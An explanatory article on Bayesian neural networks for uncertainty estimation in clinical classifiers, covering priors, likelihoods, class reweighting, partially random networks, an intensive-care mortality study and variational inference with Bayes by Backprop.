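# Bayesian neural networks for uncertainty in clinical classifiers

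## What a Bayesian neural network adds to a clinical classifier

A clinical classifier takes an X-ray, a photograph of a mole or a row of laboratory results and returns the probability that the patient has or will develop some condition. In an ordinary neural network, each weight, a number set during training, has one fixed value. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, so it returns many probabilities for the same patient, one for each set of weights drawn from the distribution. The more these probabilities differ, the more the prediction depends on the choice of weights, and a wide spread gives a clinician a reason to look again.

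### From a chest film to a probability

A classifier receives a chest film as a list of pixel brightnesses, and a patient record as a list of numbers such as age, blood pressure and test results. Each unit in the network's first layer multiplies every number in the list by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and so on. The last layer converts its total into a number between 0 and 1, or, if there are more than two possible diagnoses, produces one such number for each, with the numbers adding up to 1.

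Training starts from random weights and a set of patients whose diagnoses are on record. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis. For a patient who had pneumonia, an output of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.3. The training program works out how the total penalty would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) points out that this procedure keeps one set of weights and discards every other possible set.

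That would do little harm if the data clearly favored one set of weights, but for large networks they rarely do. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes modern networks as typically underspecified by their data, meaning that many different settings of the weights perform well. Those settings can still give different answers for a particular case, and in intensive care equally accurate models can disagree about a single patient.

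### What one probability leaves out

Suppose a pneumonia classifier returns the same score, 0.5, for two patients. The first is an adult with a faint shadow at the base of a lung, the kind of X-ray on which radiologists split evenly. About half of such patients turn out to have pneumonia, so 0.5 may be a fair summary. The second is a child, and every X-ray in the training data came from an adult. The child's score is close to arbitrary, since another training run on the same data might have produced 0.1 or 0.9.

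The same doubt applies to outputs near 0 or 1. *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), stresses that a standard classifier produces a set of scores for every input, however far from the training data, so a high score doesn't show that the case is familiar. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) cites a more extreme 2019 result by Hein and colleagues on networks built from the common zero-or-positive units mentioned above. Multiplying a training input by larger and larger numbers can make such a network's confidence arbitrarily high, even though the input soon looks nothing like the training data.

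Accuracy is measured across a population, so even a high figure doesn't show how reliable a prediction is for an individual patient. Gheiji and colleagues note that an uncertain output can prompt a second read, more imaging or a confirmatory test, but a confident wrong output does not.

### Bayes' rule for weights

Bayesian neural networks apply Bayes' rule to their weights. Doctors already encounter this rule whenever they interpret a test. The draft textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a Covid test that is right 80% of the time, in a population where 0.1% of people are infected. A positive result raises the probability of infection only to about 0.4%, because false positives far outnumber true positives. The calculation multiplies the starting probability (0.1%) by the probability of a positive test in an infected person (80%), then divides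 by the overall probability of a positive test (about 20%).

For a network, the hypothesis is a set of weights $w$, and the evidence is the training data $D$:

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The prior, $p(w)$, is the distribution that the builder assigns to the weights before seeing any patient data. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (Goan and Fookes, 2020) mentions a narrow bell curve centred on zero as one option, since the weights of trained networks tend to cluster there. The likelihood, $p(D \mid w)$, is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the recorded diagnoses, calculated by multiplying its probabilities for the correct answer across all the training patients. (Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss, so ordinary training already uses this quantity.) The posterior, $p(w \mid D)$, is the distribution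 over the weights given the data. It favours weights that fit the recorded diagnoses and that the prior did not make very improbable. The denominator $p(D)$, the evidence, is the number that makes the posterior add up to one.

Having a prior does not by itself make a network Bayesian. Ordinary training often includes a penalty on large weights, which amounts to a prior, and it then looks for the peak of the posterior. Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, objects that this procedure still bets "everything on a single hypothesis". For Wilson the defining step is to average over the weights, each set counting in proportion to its posterior probability. For a new patient $x$ and a possible diagnosis $y$, the average is

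$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m)$$

The left-hand side is the predictive distribution. The integral runs over every possible set of weights, and the sum on the right replaces it with $M$ weight samples, each a complete set of weights drawn from the posterior. All the samples count equally, because the draw itself picks probable sets more often. Valdenegro-Toro's draft prints the posterior again as a factor inside the sum, which would count it twice; the form above is the one in Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*

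This toy example uses three weight samples and invented numbers. Each entry is a probability of pneumonia, and the spread is the standard deviation of the three probabilities.

| Patient | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, faint shadow | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Child | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Adult, dense shadow | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

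For the adult with the dense shadow, averaging changes the answer. An ordinary network whose training ended at sample 1 would report 0.99, while the average is 0.83. *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks* (MacKay, 1992) called this effect "moderation" and reported that it improved performance. But for the child and the first adult, the average is 0.50 for both, so the original problem remains. Only the spread of the individual predictions separates the two patients, so a builder who stores only the average loses the distinction. Entropy and mutual information, two other summaries of the same predictions, serve a similar purpose.

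Three samples are too few in practice. With independent samples, the typical error of the average is the spread divided by the square root of $M$. For the child, this error is 0.23 with three samples and 0.04 with a hundred. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses a hundred samples.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

The uncertainty about the adult with the faint shadow is aleatoric, meaning it would remain even if one knew the right model. It comes from noise in the measurement and from real overlap between the sick and the healthy. The uncertainty about the child is epistemic, meaning it concerns which model is right, and more relevant data could reduce it. A thousand more adult films with faint shadows would leave the first adult's prediction at 0.5, while a thousand children's films would probably bring the three predictions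 for the child much closer together.

Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the difference with two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. No boundary can sort the points correctly where the clouds overlap, even with more data, while many boundaries are equally defensible where there are no points. The same book describes a training set of one hundred dogs and one cat. A classifier trained on it does tolerably well on dogs but fails on many cats until someone collects more cat pictures. A rare disease in a hospital's records presents much the same problem.

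The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the classifier receives. A CT scan might resolve the adult's shadow, so the uncertainty is irreducible only for a model that receives just plain films. Papers also classify the causes differently. Valdenegro-Toro counts wrong labels in the training data as aleatoric, whereas *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Deep Learning for Prediction of Radiation-Induced Xerostomia* (2026) measures them separately. The paper uses a Bayesian classifier to predict dry mouth after radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. It attributes aleatoric uncertainty to inherent variability in outcomes and epistemic uncertainty to insufficient or unrepresentative training data, and it suggests further clinical review or data collection where epistemic uncertainty is high.

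The spread captures only part of the epistemic uncertainty. Wilson notes that Bayesian averaging assumes that one setting of the weights is correct and that the data have not yet revealed which. As data accumulate, the posterior narrows to a single answer and the spread shrinks. If the network cannot represent the true relation between film and diagnosis, the samples can converge on a wrong answer.

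Bayesian neural networks also don't always handle unfamiliar patients as the theory suggests. Jospin and colleagues write that inputs from outside the training distribution "will have high epistemic uncertainty", which is too strong as a general claim. Izmailov and colleagues later sampled the posteriors of image and text classifiers with unusual accuracy. Their Bayesian networks detected foreign inputs well, but their predictions were surprisingly poor when the test data differed from the training data.

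### Why nobody can compute the posterior exactly

For any one set of weights, the numerator of Bayes' rule is easy to compute. It is the prior multiplied by the probabilities the network gives to the correct diagnoses of all the training patients. The evidence is hard to compute because it integrates this product over every possible set of weights. The integral has a simple formula in some simple statistical models, but not in a neural network, where the weights act through many layers of nonlinear functions.

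Brute force also fails. Trying every combination of ten values per weight takes a million runs through the training data for a network with six weights. Wilson's example of a modern network has 30 million weights, so the number of runs would be a 1 followed by 30 million zeros.

Comparing two sets of weights doesn't require the evidence, which is the same for both and cancels. But the predictive distribution is also an integral over the same enormous space, and the posterior has many separate peaks, so a method that explores one peak may miss others that fit equally well. Developers therefore use an approximate posterior, either a simpler distribution or a collection of weight samples. Faster computers have not removed the obstacle, and *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) still describes exact inference as intractable for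 modern networks. Every clinical result for a Bayesian neural network therefore comes from an approximation, and a failure may be due to that approximation rather than to the Bayesian approach.

### Where the method came from

Bayesian neural networks are older than deep learning. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) lists a 1989 paper by Tishby and Solla among the early sources. According to Goan and Fookes, the first work showed that a prior over the weights yields a posterior through Bayes' theorem, but it offered no practical way to compute one. Denker and LeCun then proposed the Laplace approximation, which fits a bell curve around the best set of weights. MacKay's *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (1992) developed a working method that put error bars on both the weights and the outputs.

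In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, Neal (1996) instead sampled the weights with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that draw samples more often from regions where the posterior is high. Neal argued that Bayesian methods let people use complex networks on limited data without fear of overfitting, or fitting quirks of the training set that do not recur in new cases. Overfitting is also a concern for clinical researchers with only a few hundred patients.

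These methods suited small networks. Interest returned with deep learning, and *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015) introduced Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm that learns a distribution over the weights using the same kind of gradient steps and the same graphics processors as ordinary training.

### The steps in building one

Jospin and colleagues divide the work into design, training and use. A clinical classifier also needs several checks, and the full process is roughly as follows.

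1. Choose the network's architecture, the likelihood and the prior, and decide which weights get a distribution. Some layers can keep fixed values.
2. Train the network by fitting an approximate posterior or collecting weight samples.
3. Run each new patient through the network once per weight sample, and keep the individual predictions along with their average.
4. On patients outside the training set, compare the predicted probabilities with what happened, then set the level of uncertainty above which a case goes to a clinician.
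5. Repeat the test on patients and equipment unlike those in the training data.
6. Measure the extra computing cost, and find out whether a simpler method does as well.
7. Decide how the clinician will see the uncertainty, and what they should do about it.

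## Choosing the likelihood, the prior and the weights to make random

An ordinary classifier already has a likelihood and, if its training penalises large weights, a prior. In a Bayesian network, the developer must also choose which weights get a distribution, and the choices of likelihood and prior matter more. An arbitrary penalty in ordinary training shifts the single set of weights that the developer keeps, but the same penalty, used as a prior in a Bayesian network, also changes the width of the posterior and therefore how certain the classifier appears about each patient.

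### Cross-entropy as a likelihood

Taking the negative logarithm of Bayes' rule turns its products into sums. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, start from this form:

$$-\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) \;-\; \log p(w) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy, added up over all $n$ training patients, and the second comes from the prior.

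Most software minimises the average cross-entropy instead of the sum. This is harmless in ordinary training, because dividing the whole objective by $n$ doesn't change which weights minimise it, but Bayes' rule needs the sum. Suppose two sets of weights differ by 0.01 in average loss on 1,000 patients. Their summed losses differ by 10, so the likelihood of the better set is about 22,000 times higher. A developer who mistakenly uses the average in Bayes' rule gets a factor of only 1.01, because the average gives all 1,000 patients together the weight of one.

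The sum also treats each film as independent evidence, so two films of the same person on consecutive days count twice, although the second adds little information.

### Reweighting a rare disease

If 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, a network can reach 90% accuracy by calling everyone healthy. The common remedy, according to *Loss-Calibrated Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2018), is to give the rare class more weight in the loss. Lazic (2025), in *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models*, does this in a Bayesian model by raising each patient's likelihood to a power. The powers are inversely proportional to the size of the patient's class and add up to the number of patients. In this example, each sick patient gets a power of 5 and each healthy patient about 0.56, so each group counts as 500 patients.

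Fixing the total weight prevents the weighting from inflating the amount of evidence. If a developer multiplies the loss for the sick by nine and leaves the healthy unchanged, the data count as 1,800 patients, and the posterior narrows as though the data included 800 more people.

Even with the total fixed, the output no longer means what a clinician would take it to mean. Take a group of patients with indistinguishable films, 10% of whom have the disease. The probability that best fits the weighted data is

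$$\frac{5 \times 0.1}{5 \times 0.1 + 0.56 \times 0.9} \approx 0.5$$

so the classifier reports a 50% risk for people whose risk is 10%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found this pattern in clinical logistic regression, a simpler kind of model. Corrections for imbalance did not improve the AUC, but they led to strong overestimates of risk, which were worst for the rarest outcomes. With an ovarian tumour, an inflated risk of malignancy could send a patient to specialised surgery too quickly. More flexible models don't escape the problem. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, which deals with deaths after heart surgery, cites work by Welvaars and colleagues in which resampling improved the ranking of patients for some machine-learning methods but often made them predict too many events.

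Bayes' rule does not call for the correction either. *When resampling/reweighting improves feature learning in imbalanced classification?* (2024) shows in a toy model that the posterior does not depend on the class weights if the likelihood describes how the data arose. Developers usually reweight because a missed cancer does more harm than a false alarm. Lazic includes this difference in harm in the Bayesian update itself. A developer can also leave the likelihood unchanged and lower the probability at which the classifier raises an alarm, which seems better wherever clinicians will read the probabilities.

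### Augmentation and batch normalisation

Medical image collections are often small, so developers augment them. On each pass through the data, the training program replaces every film with a slightly rotated, cropped or brightened copy and keeps the original label. Some changes are unsafe in medicine (a mirror-image chest film puts the heart on the wrong side), but even the safe ones cause problems for the likelihood. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues explain why in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (2021).

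The copies don't count as new patients because their labels are not independent: the radiologist read only the original film. Nobody can say how many copies to count, either, since there are infinitely many rotations between zero and five degrees, and counting them all would overwhelm the prior.

The usual procedure, which uses one random copy at a time, avoids the counting problem but has another. Over many passes, it maximises the average log probability across copies, and converting these averages back does not generally give probabilities that sum to 1. If a network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.9 on one crop of a film and 0.5 on another, averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.67 for pneumonia and 0.22 for no pneumonia. These sum to 0.89, and the shortfall varies with the film and the weights.

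Nabarro and colleagues solve this problem by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the example this gives 0.7 and 0.3, which do add up to 1. The drawback is that the network must process several copies of each film at every step. The calculation is exact with a small, fixed set of copies, and with random copies it gets closer to the right value as their number grows.

Others keep the usual procedure but reinterpret it. Wenzel and colleagues show that the procedure yields a legitimate posterior under a different prior, though that prior contains a factor for every training case, so it is hardly a belief held before seeing the data. They conclude that developers should not increase $n$, the number of training images, to allow for augmentation. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues instead that raising the likelihood to a suitable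 power can make up for the distortion. The disagreement matters in practice because some published methods multiply $n$ by 5 or 10 to account for augmentation. This narrows the posterior and reduces the spread of predictions for every patient, even though the data contain no new patients.

Batch normalisation causes a different problem. It rescales each unit's output using the mean and standard deviation over a batch, the group of images processed together. During training, the probability for one patient's film therefore depends on the other films in the batch, and the likelihood no longer splits into one factor per patient. Izmailov and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with filter response normalisation, which treats each image separately. A clinical developer can do the same, but many ready-made image networks have batch normalisation built in, and the accuracy lost by giving them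 up may outweigh the benefit of a likelihood that splits by patient.

### The Gaussian prior and its scale

The default prior is the zero-centred bell curve, with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ for every weight. Its negative logarithm is the sum of the squared weights divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. This is the familiar penalty known as weight decay or L2 regularisation, an equivalence that *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019) traces to MacKay's formulation. For software that minimises the average loss plus $\lambda$ times the sum of squares, the conversion is

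$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2n\sigma^2}$$

With 10,000 patients and a $\sigma$ of 0.1, $\lambda$ is 0.005. If the developer then retrains the model at a hospital with 500 patients and keeps the same $\lambda$, the prior's implied $\sigma$ rises to about 0.45, even though nobody's beliefs about the weights have changed.

The prior is easy to confuse with the random initial weights used in ordinary training, which are also often drawn from a normal distribution. Valdenegro-Toro points out that the initial weights only determine where training starts, and the weights can then move to any value. The prior continues to influence the weights throughout training.

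Developers can choose $\sigma$ by working out what it implies about the classifier's predictions, since few people have a view on how large an individual weight should be. If a final unit adds up 1,000 inputs of size 1, and each weight has a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of about 32. The function that turns this sum into a probability will then usually return a value very close to 0 or 1, so the developer has assumed an extremely confident classifier before seeing any patient data. Reducing the variance of each weight to 1/1,000 lowers the standard deviation of the sum to 1, and typical outputs then fall between about 0.27 and 0.73.

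A developer can check this for a whole network by drawing weights from the prior and running real images through the untrained network. Wenzel and colleagues tried this on a 20-layer image network with a $\sigma$ of 1, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Within each draw, the network favoured the same few classes for almost every photograph. The average over 100 draws was close to an even split among the ten classes, so checking only the average would have missed the problem. With such a prior, a pneumonia classifier would start from a mixture of networks that each diagnose either almost everyone or almost no one.

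A smaller $\sigma$ doesn't necessarily help. In a small network with five inputs and three classes, Wenzel and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ of 1 put all the outputs in one class, while a $\sigma$ of 0.05 gave outputs that barely depended on the input. For that network they settled on a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to each layer, with a narrow prior for the biases (the constants added to each unit's sum). In the 20-layer network, similar scaling still produced nearly the same prediction for every photograph.

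*Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Fortuin, 2021) gives a geometric reason to distrust the standard Gaussian as an "uninformative" prior. In many dimensions, almost all its mass lies in a thin shell. For the network of 30 million weights mentioned earlier, nearly every weight vector drawn with a $\sigma$ of 1 has a length within a few units of 5,477. The prior therefore all but rules out weight vectors much closer to zero, even though its density peaks at zero.

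It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Izmailov and colleagues, who used a great deal of computation to sample the posterior, found good performance over a wide range of scales. But their training sets held tens of thousands of examples, and the influence of the prior fades in proportion to $1/n$. Clinical data sets are often much smaller. When Wenzel and colleagues cut down their training sets, the Bayesian network deteriorated more slowly than an ordinarily trained one on photographs, but faster on film reviews. A hospital with 500 scans can't tell from either result what to expect, so the check with untrained networks is worth the few minutes it takes.

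### Other priors

Fortuin's review covers many alternatives. Under heavy-tailed priors, such as the Student-t and Laplace distributions, most weights are likely to be small but a few can be large. The horseshoe prior gives each weight its own random scale, which pushes many weights even closer to zero. That may suit a table of several hundred laboratory values of which only a few matter, and Fortuin mentions genomics as a field where researchers can use what they know about the signal-to-noise ratio. For image networks, some priors give higher probability to similar weights for neighbouring pixels.

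Another approach is to state beliefs about the predictions and let an algorithm find weights to match. Noise-contrastive priors encode the belief that epistemic uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data, which is desirable for the child in the adult data set. Other methods can limit the output for certain inputs. The natural measure of distance between a neural network's distribution over functions and the usual target, a Gaussian process, is infinite or undefined, so these methods rely on further approximations.

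A developer can also learn the prior from data, either by choosing the scale that maximizes the evidence $p(D)$ or by training on related tasks first. For example, a network for a rare lung disease might take its prior from a network trained on common lung diseases. *Active and transfer learning with partially Bayesian neural networks* (2025) does something similar in materials science, setting the prior from the weights of an ordinary trained network. None of these priors has replaced the Gaussian, partly because the Gaussian is convenient. Support for the alternatives comes mainly from standard benchmarks, not from patients.

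### Randomness in part of the network

Describing a weight with a bell curve takes two numbers, a mean and a standard deviation, instead of one, so making every weight random roughly doubles the storage the model needs. According to Valdenegro-Toro, making only the output layer's weights random gives a fast model with poor uncertainty estimates, while making weights random in many layers improves the estimates but slows the model and can cause the training of a large network to collapse.

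Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, dispute that more randomness is better. Their theorem uses the facts that any random outcome can be written as a fixed function of the input and some independent noise, and that a wide enough ordinary network can approximate any continuous function. A network therefore needs only a source of noise somewhere before its last layer, and $n$ random biases are enough for an outcome made up of $n$ continuous numbers. Making a whole layer random can do harm, because the noise may destroy information about the input.

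For a clinical classifier, the theorem doesn't establish how much predictions from different samples of the weights should vary for an unfamiliar patient. It concerns aleatoric uncertainty, and Sharma and colleagues note that classification is an easier case because a network with fixed weights can already output the right probability for each diagnosis.

Their experiments are more informative. Across eight data sets and four ways of approximating the posterior, they found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. With a mean-field approximation on CIFAR-10, the fully random network got 94.7% of the photographs right, against 95.6% for an ordinary network. A network with random weights only in its output layer and last block of layers matched the ordinary network's accuracy and had the lowest cross-entropy (0.168, against 0.187 for the ordinary network and 0.214 for the fully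 random one). Making only the input layer random gave an accuracy of 95.7% and a cross-entropy of 0.187, practically the same as the ordinary network. So part of the result is that the fully random mean-field network performed poorly.

The pattern also appeared with better approximations, so that explanation is incomplete. On small tabular datasets, Sharma and colleagues sampled the posterior of more and more weights and tested the networks on a range of values missing from the training set. As the number of sampled weights grew, performance first improved and then got worse. The best subset also changed with the approximation, so a developer cannot apply a recommendation from one method to another.

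A later test suggests otherwise. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) compared an 18-layer image network in which all the weights were random with one in which only the last layer was random. After training on CIFAR-10, the two were about equally good at telling foreign images from familiar ones, but the fully random network did better on CINIC-10, a harder set of photographs. Random weights near the output may be enough only for easy tasks.

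The random subset need not consist of whole layers either. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) trains an ordinary network, ranks the units in each layer and makes the top few random, along with the weights that connect them.

### Two hundred networks for intensive care

The most detailed clinical comparison is *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, by Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020). They used a recurrent network, which reads a record in time order, to predict from intensive-care patients' records whether they would die in hospital. Its first layer turns each drug, test or word in the clinical notes into a list of numbers called an embedding. The network combines the embeddings day by day, and its later layers produce a probability of death. The study used two data sets, MIMIC-III, which covers 46,520 patients at a Boston hospital,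 and eICU, which covers more than 200,000 admissions across the United States.

They first trained 200 ordinary networks on MIMIC-III that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The networks were interchangeable by the usual measures. Their AUC on the test patients averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, and their predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall. But for some patients, the highest and lowest predictions differed by as much as 57.5 percentage points.

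That figure is a range, which grows with the number of networks. If the 200 predictions followed a bell curve, it would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 10 points, which is still large enough to change decisions. Dusenberry and colleagues gave each network its own alarm threshold, set to catch 70% of deaths. For one patient they show, the networks agreed on whether to raise the alarm, and for another they were deeply divided. If a hospital installed only one of these networks, the second patient's alarm would depend on which one it happened to install.

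The differences also varied across patients. Networks that did better for men tended to do worse for women (correlation −0.44). Disagreement rose with age, as did the death rate.

Dusenberry and colleagues then built five Bayesian versions, with random weights in different places, and drew 200 weight samples from each. The table gives the results on the test patients as percentages. Precision-recall is the area under a curve that plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of deaths caught. It is more sensitive than the AUC to false alarms when deaths are rare.

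| Random weights | MIMIC-III precision-recall | MIMIC-III AUC | eICU precision-recall | eICU AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (average of 200 networks) | 39.2 | 86.4 | 22.0 | 78.7 |
| Embeddings | 39.8 | 86.1 | 22.4 | 77.3 |
| Output layer | 37.0 | 85.7 | 19.4 | 75.8 |
| Hidden and output layers | 38.9 | 86.1 | 21.4 | 78.2 |
| Recurrent, hidden and output layers | 38.6 | 85.4 | 21.5 | 78.1 |
| All | 38.3 | 85.5 | 22.8 | 78.2 |

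Random embeddings gave the best precision-recall on MIMIC-III, and the fully Bayesian network gave the best on eICU. The average of 200 ordinary networks had the highest AUC on both. A random output layer alone, the most popular option and the one that needs the least computation, had the lowest precision-recall on both.

The evidence for the first of these results is weak. The embedding version beat the ordinary network's average by 0.6 points, which is also that network's standard deviation across seeds, and each Bayesian result came from one training run. The versions also differed in more than which weights were random, because an automatic search chose the settings for each, including a prior $\sigma$ between 0.15 and 0.29. The search gave the fully Bayesian network a recurrent layer of 16 units and no hidden layer, while the embedding version had a recurrent layer of 1,024 units and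 a hidden layer of 512. The evidence that a random output layer performs poorly is stronger, since that version had the same architecture as the embedding version and scored about three points lower on each data set.

In the comparison of likelihoods, the average of ordinary networks has a cross-entropy of 0.1435 on the eICU validation patients and 0.2435 on the test patients. No Bayesian version's cross-entropy rises by more than 0.02 between the two sets, so the 0.2435 may be a misprint. If it is, the claim that the Bayesian versions match or beat the ordinary average on this measure has much less support on eICU.

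Convenience is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy to make the embeddings random. The model with random embeddings stored 7.2 million numbers, compared with 6.2 million for each of the 200 ordinary networks. For the four patients that Dusenberry and colleagues plotted, its predictions varied in much the same way as those of the 200 networks. A developer can also look up which inputs have the most uncertain embeddings. Common words in the notes, such as "the" and "with", had narrow distributions, while "labwork", which occurred 272 times in the training data, had one of the widest.

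### Matching the doubts of clinicians

Developers can choose which weights to make random by how closely the model's uncertainty matches that of human readers, as well as by accuracy. In *Uncertainty-Aware Classification*, Kampen, Reimann and colleagues (2026) varied the random subset on two medical classification tasks and found that this match depended on the subset. Agreement between a Bayesian classifier's uncertainty and that of doctors may therefore be a side effect of which layers were random.

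Other studies have found weak agreement at best between model and human uncertainty. Manzo and Ive (2025), in *Hesitation is defeat?*, compared a language model's uncertainty with the hedging in radiologists' written reports and found a modest correlation. *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models* (2025) found no clear correlation, although the correlation improved when the training labels included disagreements among human annotators.

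But close agreement between the classifier's uncertainty and the radiologist's may not be desirable. If the classifier is unsure about the same films that puzzle the radiologist, it refers the cases where a second opinion is least useful. A model that is unsure about different films can refer cases that the radiologist finds easy. Kampen and colleagues therefore choose which weights to make random so as to improve the final decision, which combines the model's prediction with the human's and accounts for the human's uncertainty.

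## Training the weight distribution by variational inference

Once a developer has chosen the likelihood, the prior and which weights are random, Bayes' rule determines the posterior, but it cannot be computed exactly. In variational inference, the developer picks a family of simple distributions, usually an independent bell curve for each weight, and training searches it for the member closest to the posterior. The main weakness is that, in a large network, the penalty for departing from the prior can far outweigh the patients' data.

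### The objective

Let $q(w)$ stand for the approximate posterior. The usual measure of its distance from the posterior is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average over weights drawn from $q$:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w \mid D)\big]$$

It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It can't be computed directly, because it contains the posterior. But Bayes' rule turns $\log p(w \mid D)$ into $\log p(D \mid w) + \log p(w) - \log p(D)$, and rearranging gives

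$$\log p(D) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)}_{\text{the objective}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w \mid D)\big)$$

The left-hand side, the log evidence, doesn't depend on $q$, so any change to $q$ that raises the objective reduces the divergence between $q$ and the posterior by the same amount, even though the divergence remains unknown. Since a divergence is never negative, the objective never exceeds the log evidence, which is why it is usually called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

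The objective's first term, the expected log-likelihood, is the negative of the total cross-entropy on the training patients, averaged over weight samples from $q$. Maximising this term alone would shrink every bell curve to a point, which is equivalent to ordinary training. The divergence from the prior counteracts this because it grows as a bell curve moves away from the prior's centre or becomes narrower than the prior.

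Because the objective averages over $q$, it heavily penalises a $q$ that includes weights the posterior makes improbable, but barely penalises one that misses a whole group of probable weights. The fitted $q$ therefore tends to cover one peak of the posterior and to be too narrow, so the spread of predictions for a patient tends to be too small.

### Bayes by Backprop

The standard algorithm is Bayes by Backprop, from Blundell and colleagues' *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. For each weight, it stores a mean $\mu$ and a number $\rho$ that sets the standard deviation through $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which is positive for any $\rho$. For example, a $\rho$ of −2.25 gives a $\sigma$ of 0.1.

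The training program has to work out how the loss would change if $\mu$ or $\sigma$ moved slightly, but the loss depends on a random draw of the weights. The solution is to draw a number $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and set

$$w = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$$

With $\epsilon$ held fixed, $w$ is an ordinary function of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Raising $\mu$ by 0.01 raises $w$ by 0.01, and raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 changes $w$ by $0.01\epsilon$. Backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing gradients, gives the effect of $w$ on the loss, and the chain rule then gives the effects of $\mu$ and $\sigma$ through $w$.

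For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation $s$, the algorithm is:

```
choose starting values for mu and rho
repeat:
    take a batch of b patients from the n in the training set
    sigma = log(1 + exp(rho))
    eps   = one standard normal draw per weight
    w     = mu + sigma * eps
    loss  = (n / b) * total cross-entropy on the batch, using w
    g     = gradient of loss with respect to w

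    grad_mu    = g + mu / s^2
    grad_sigma = g * eps + sigma / s^2 - 1 / sigma
    grad_rho   = grad_sigma / (1 + exp(-rho))

    mu  = mu  - step * grad_mu
    rho = rho - step * grad_rho
```

The terms without $g$ are the gradient of the divergence from the prior. Blundell and colleagues instead estimated the divergence by evaluating $\log q(w) - \log p(w)$ at the sampled weights, which also works for priors that have no formula for the divergence. Where they could try both versions, they found no difference in performance.

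Take a weight with $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and a standard normal prior. If $\epsilon$ is −1.2, the program uses a weight of 0.38. If $g$ is 3 there, the gradient for $\mu$ is 3.5 and the gradient for $\sigma$ is −3.6 + 0.1 − 10 = −13.5, so this step lowers the mean and widens the bell curve. Over many draws, the average of $g\epsilon$ is $\sigma$ times the curvature of the loss, $c$, and the standard deviation settles where

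$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{c + 1/s^2}$$

If small changes to a weight raise the loss sharply, $c$ is large and the bell curve is narrow. If the weight has no effect on the loss, $\sigma$ equals $s$, the prior's standard deviation.

Blundell and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers. The table shows the percentage of test digits each network misclassified. Dropout switches off random units during training. The mixture prior combines a wide bell curve with a very narrow one.

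| Units per layer | Ordinary training | Dropout | Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.83 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.36 |
| 800 | 1.84 | 1.33 | 1.99 | 1.34 |
| 1,200 | 1.88 | 1.36 | 2.04 | 1.32 |

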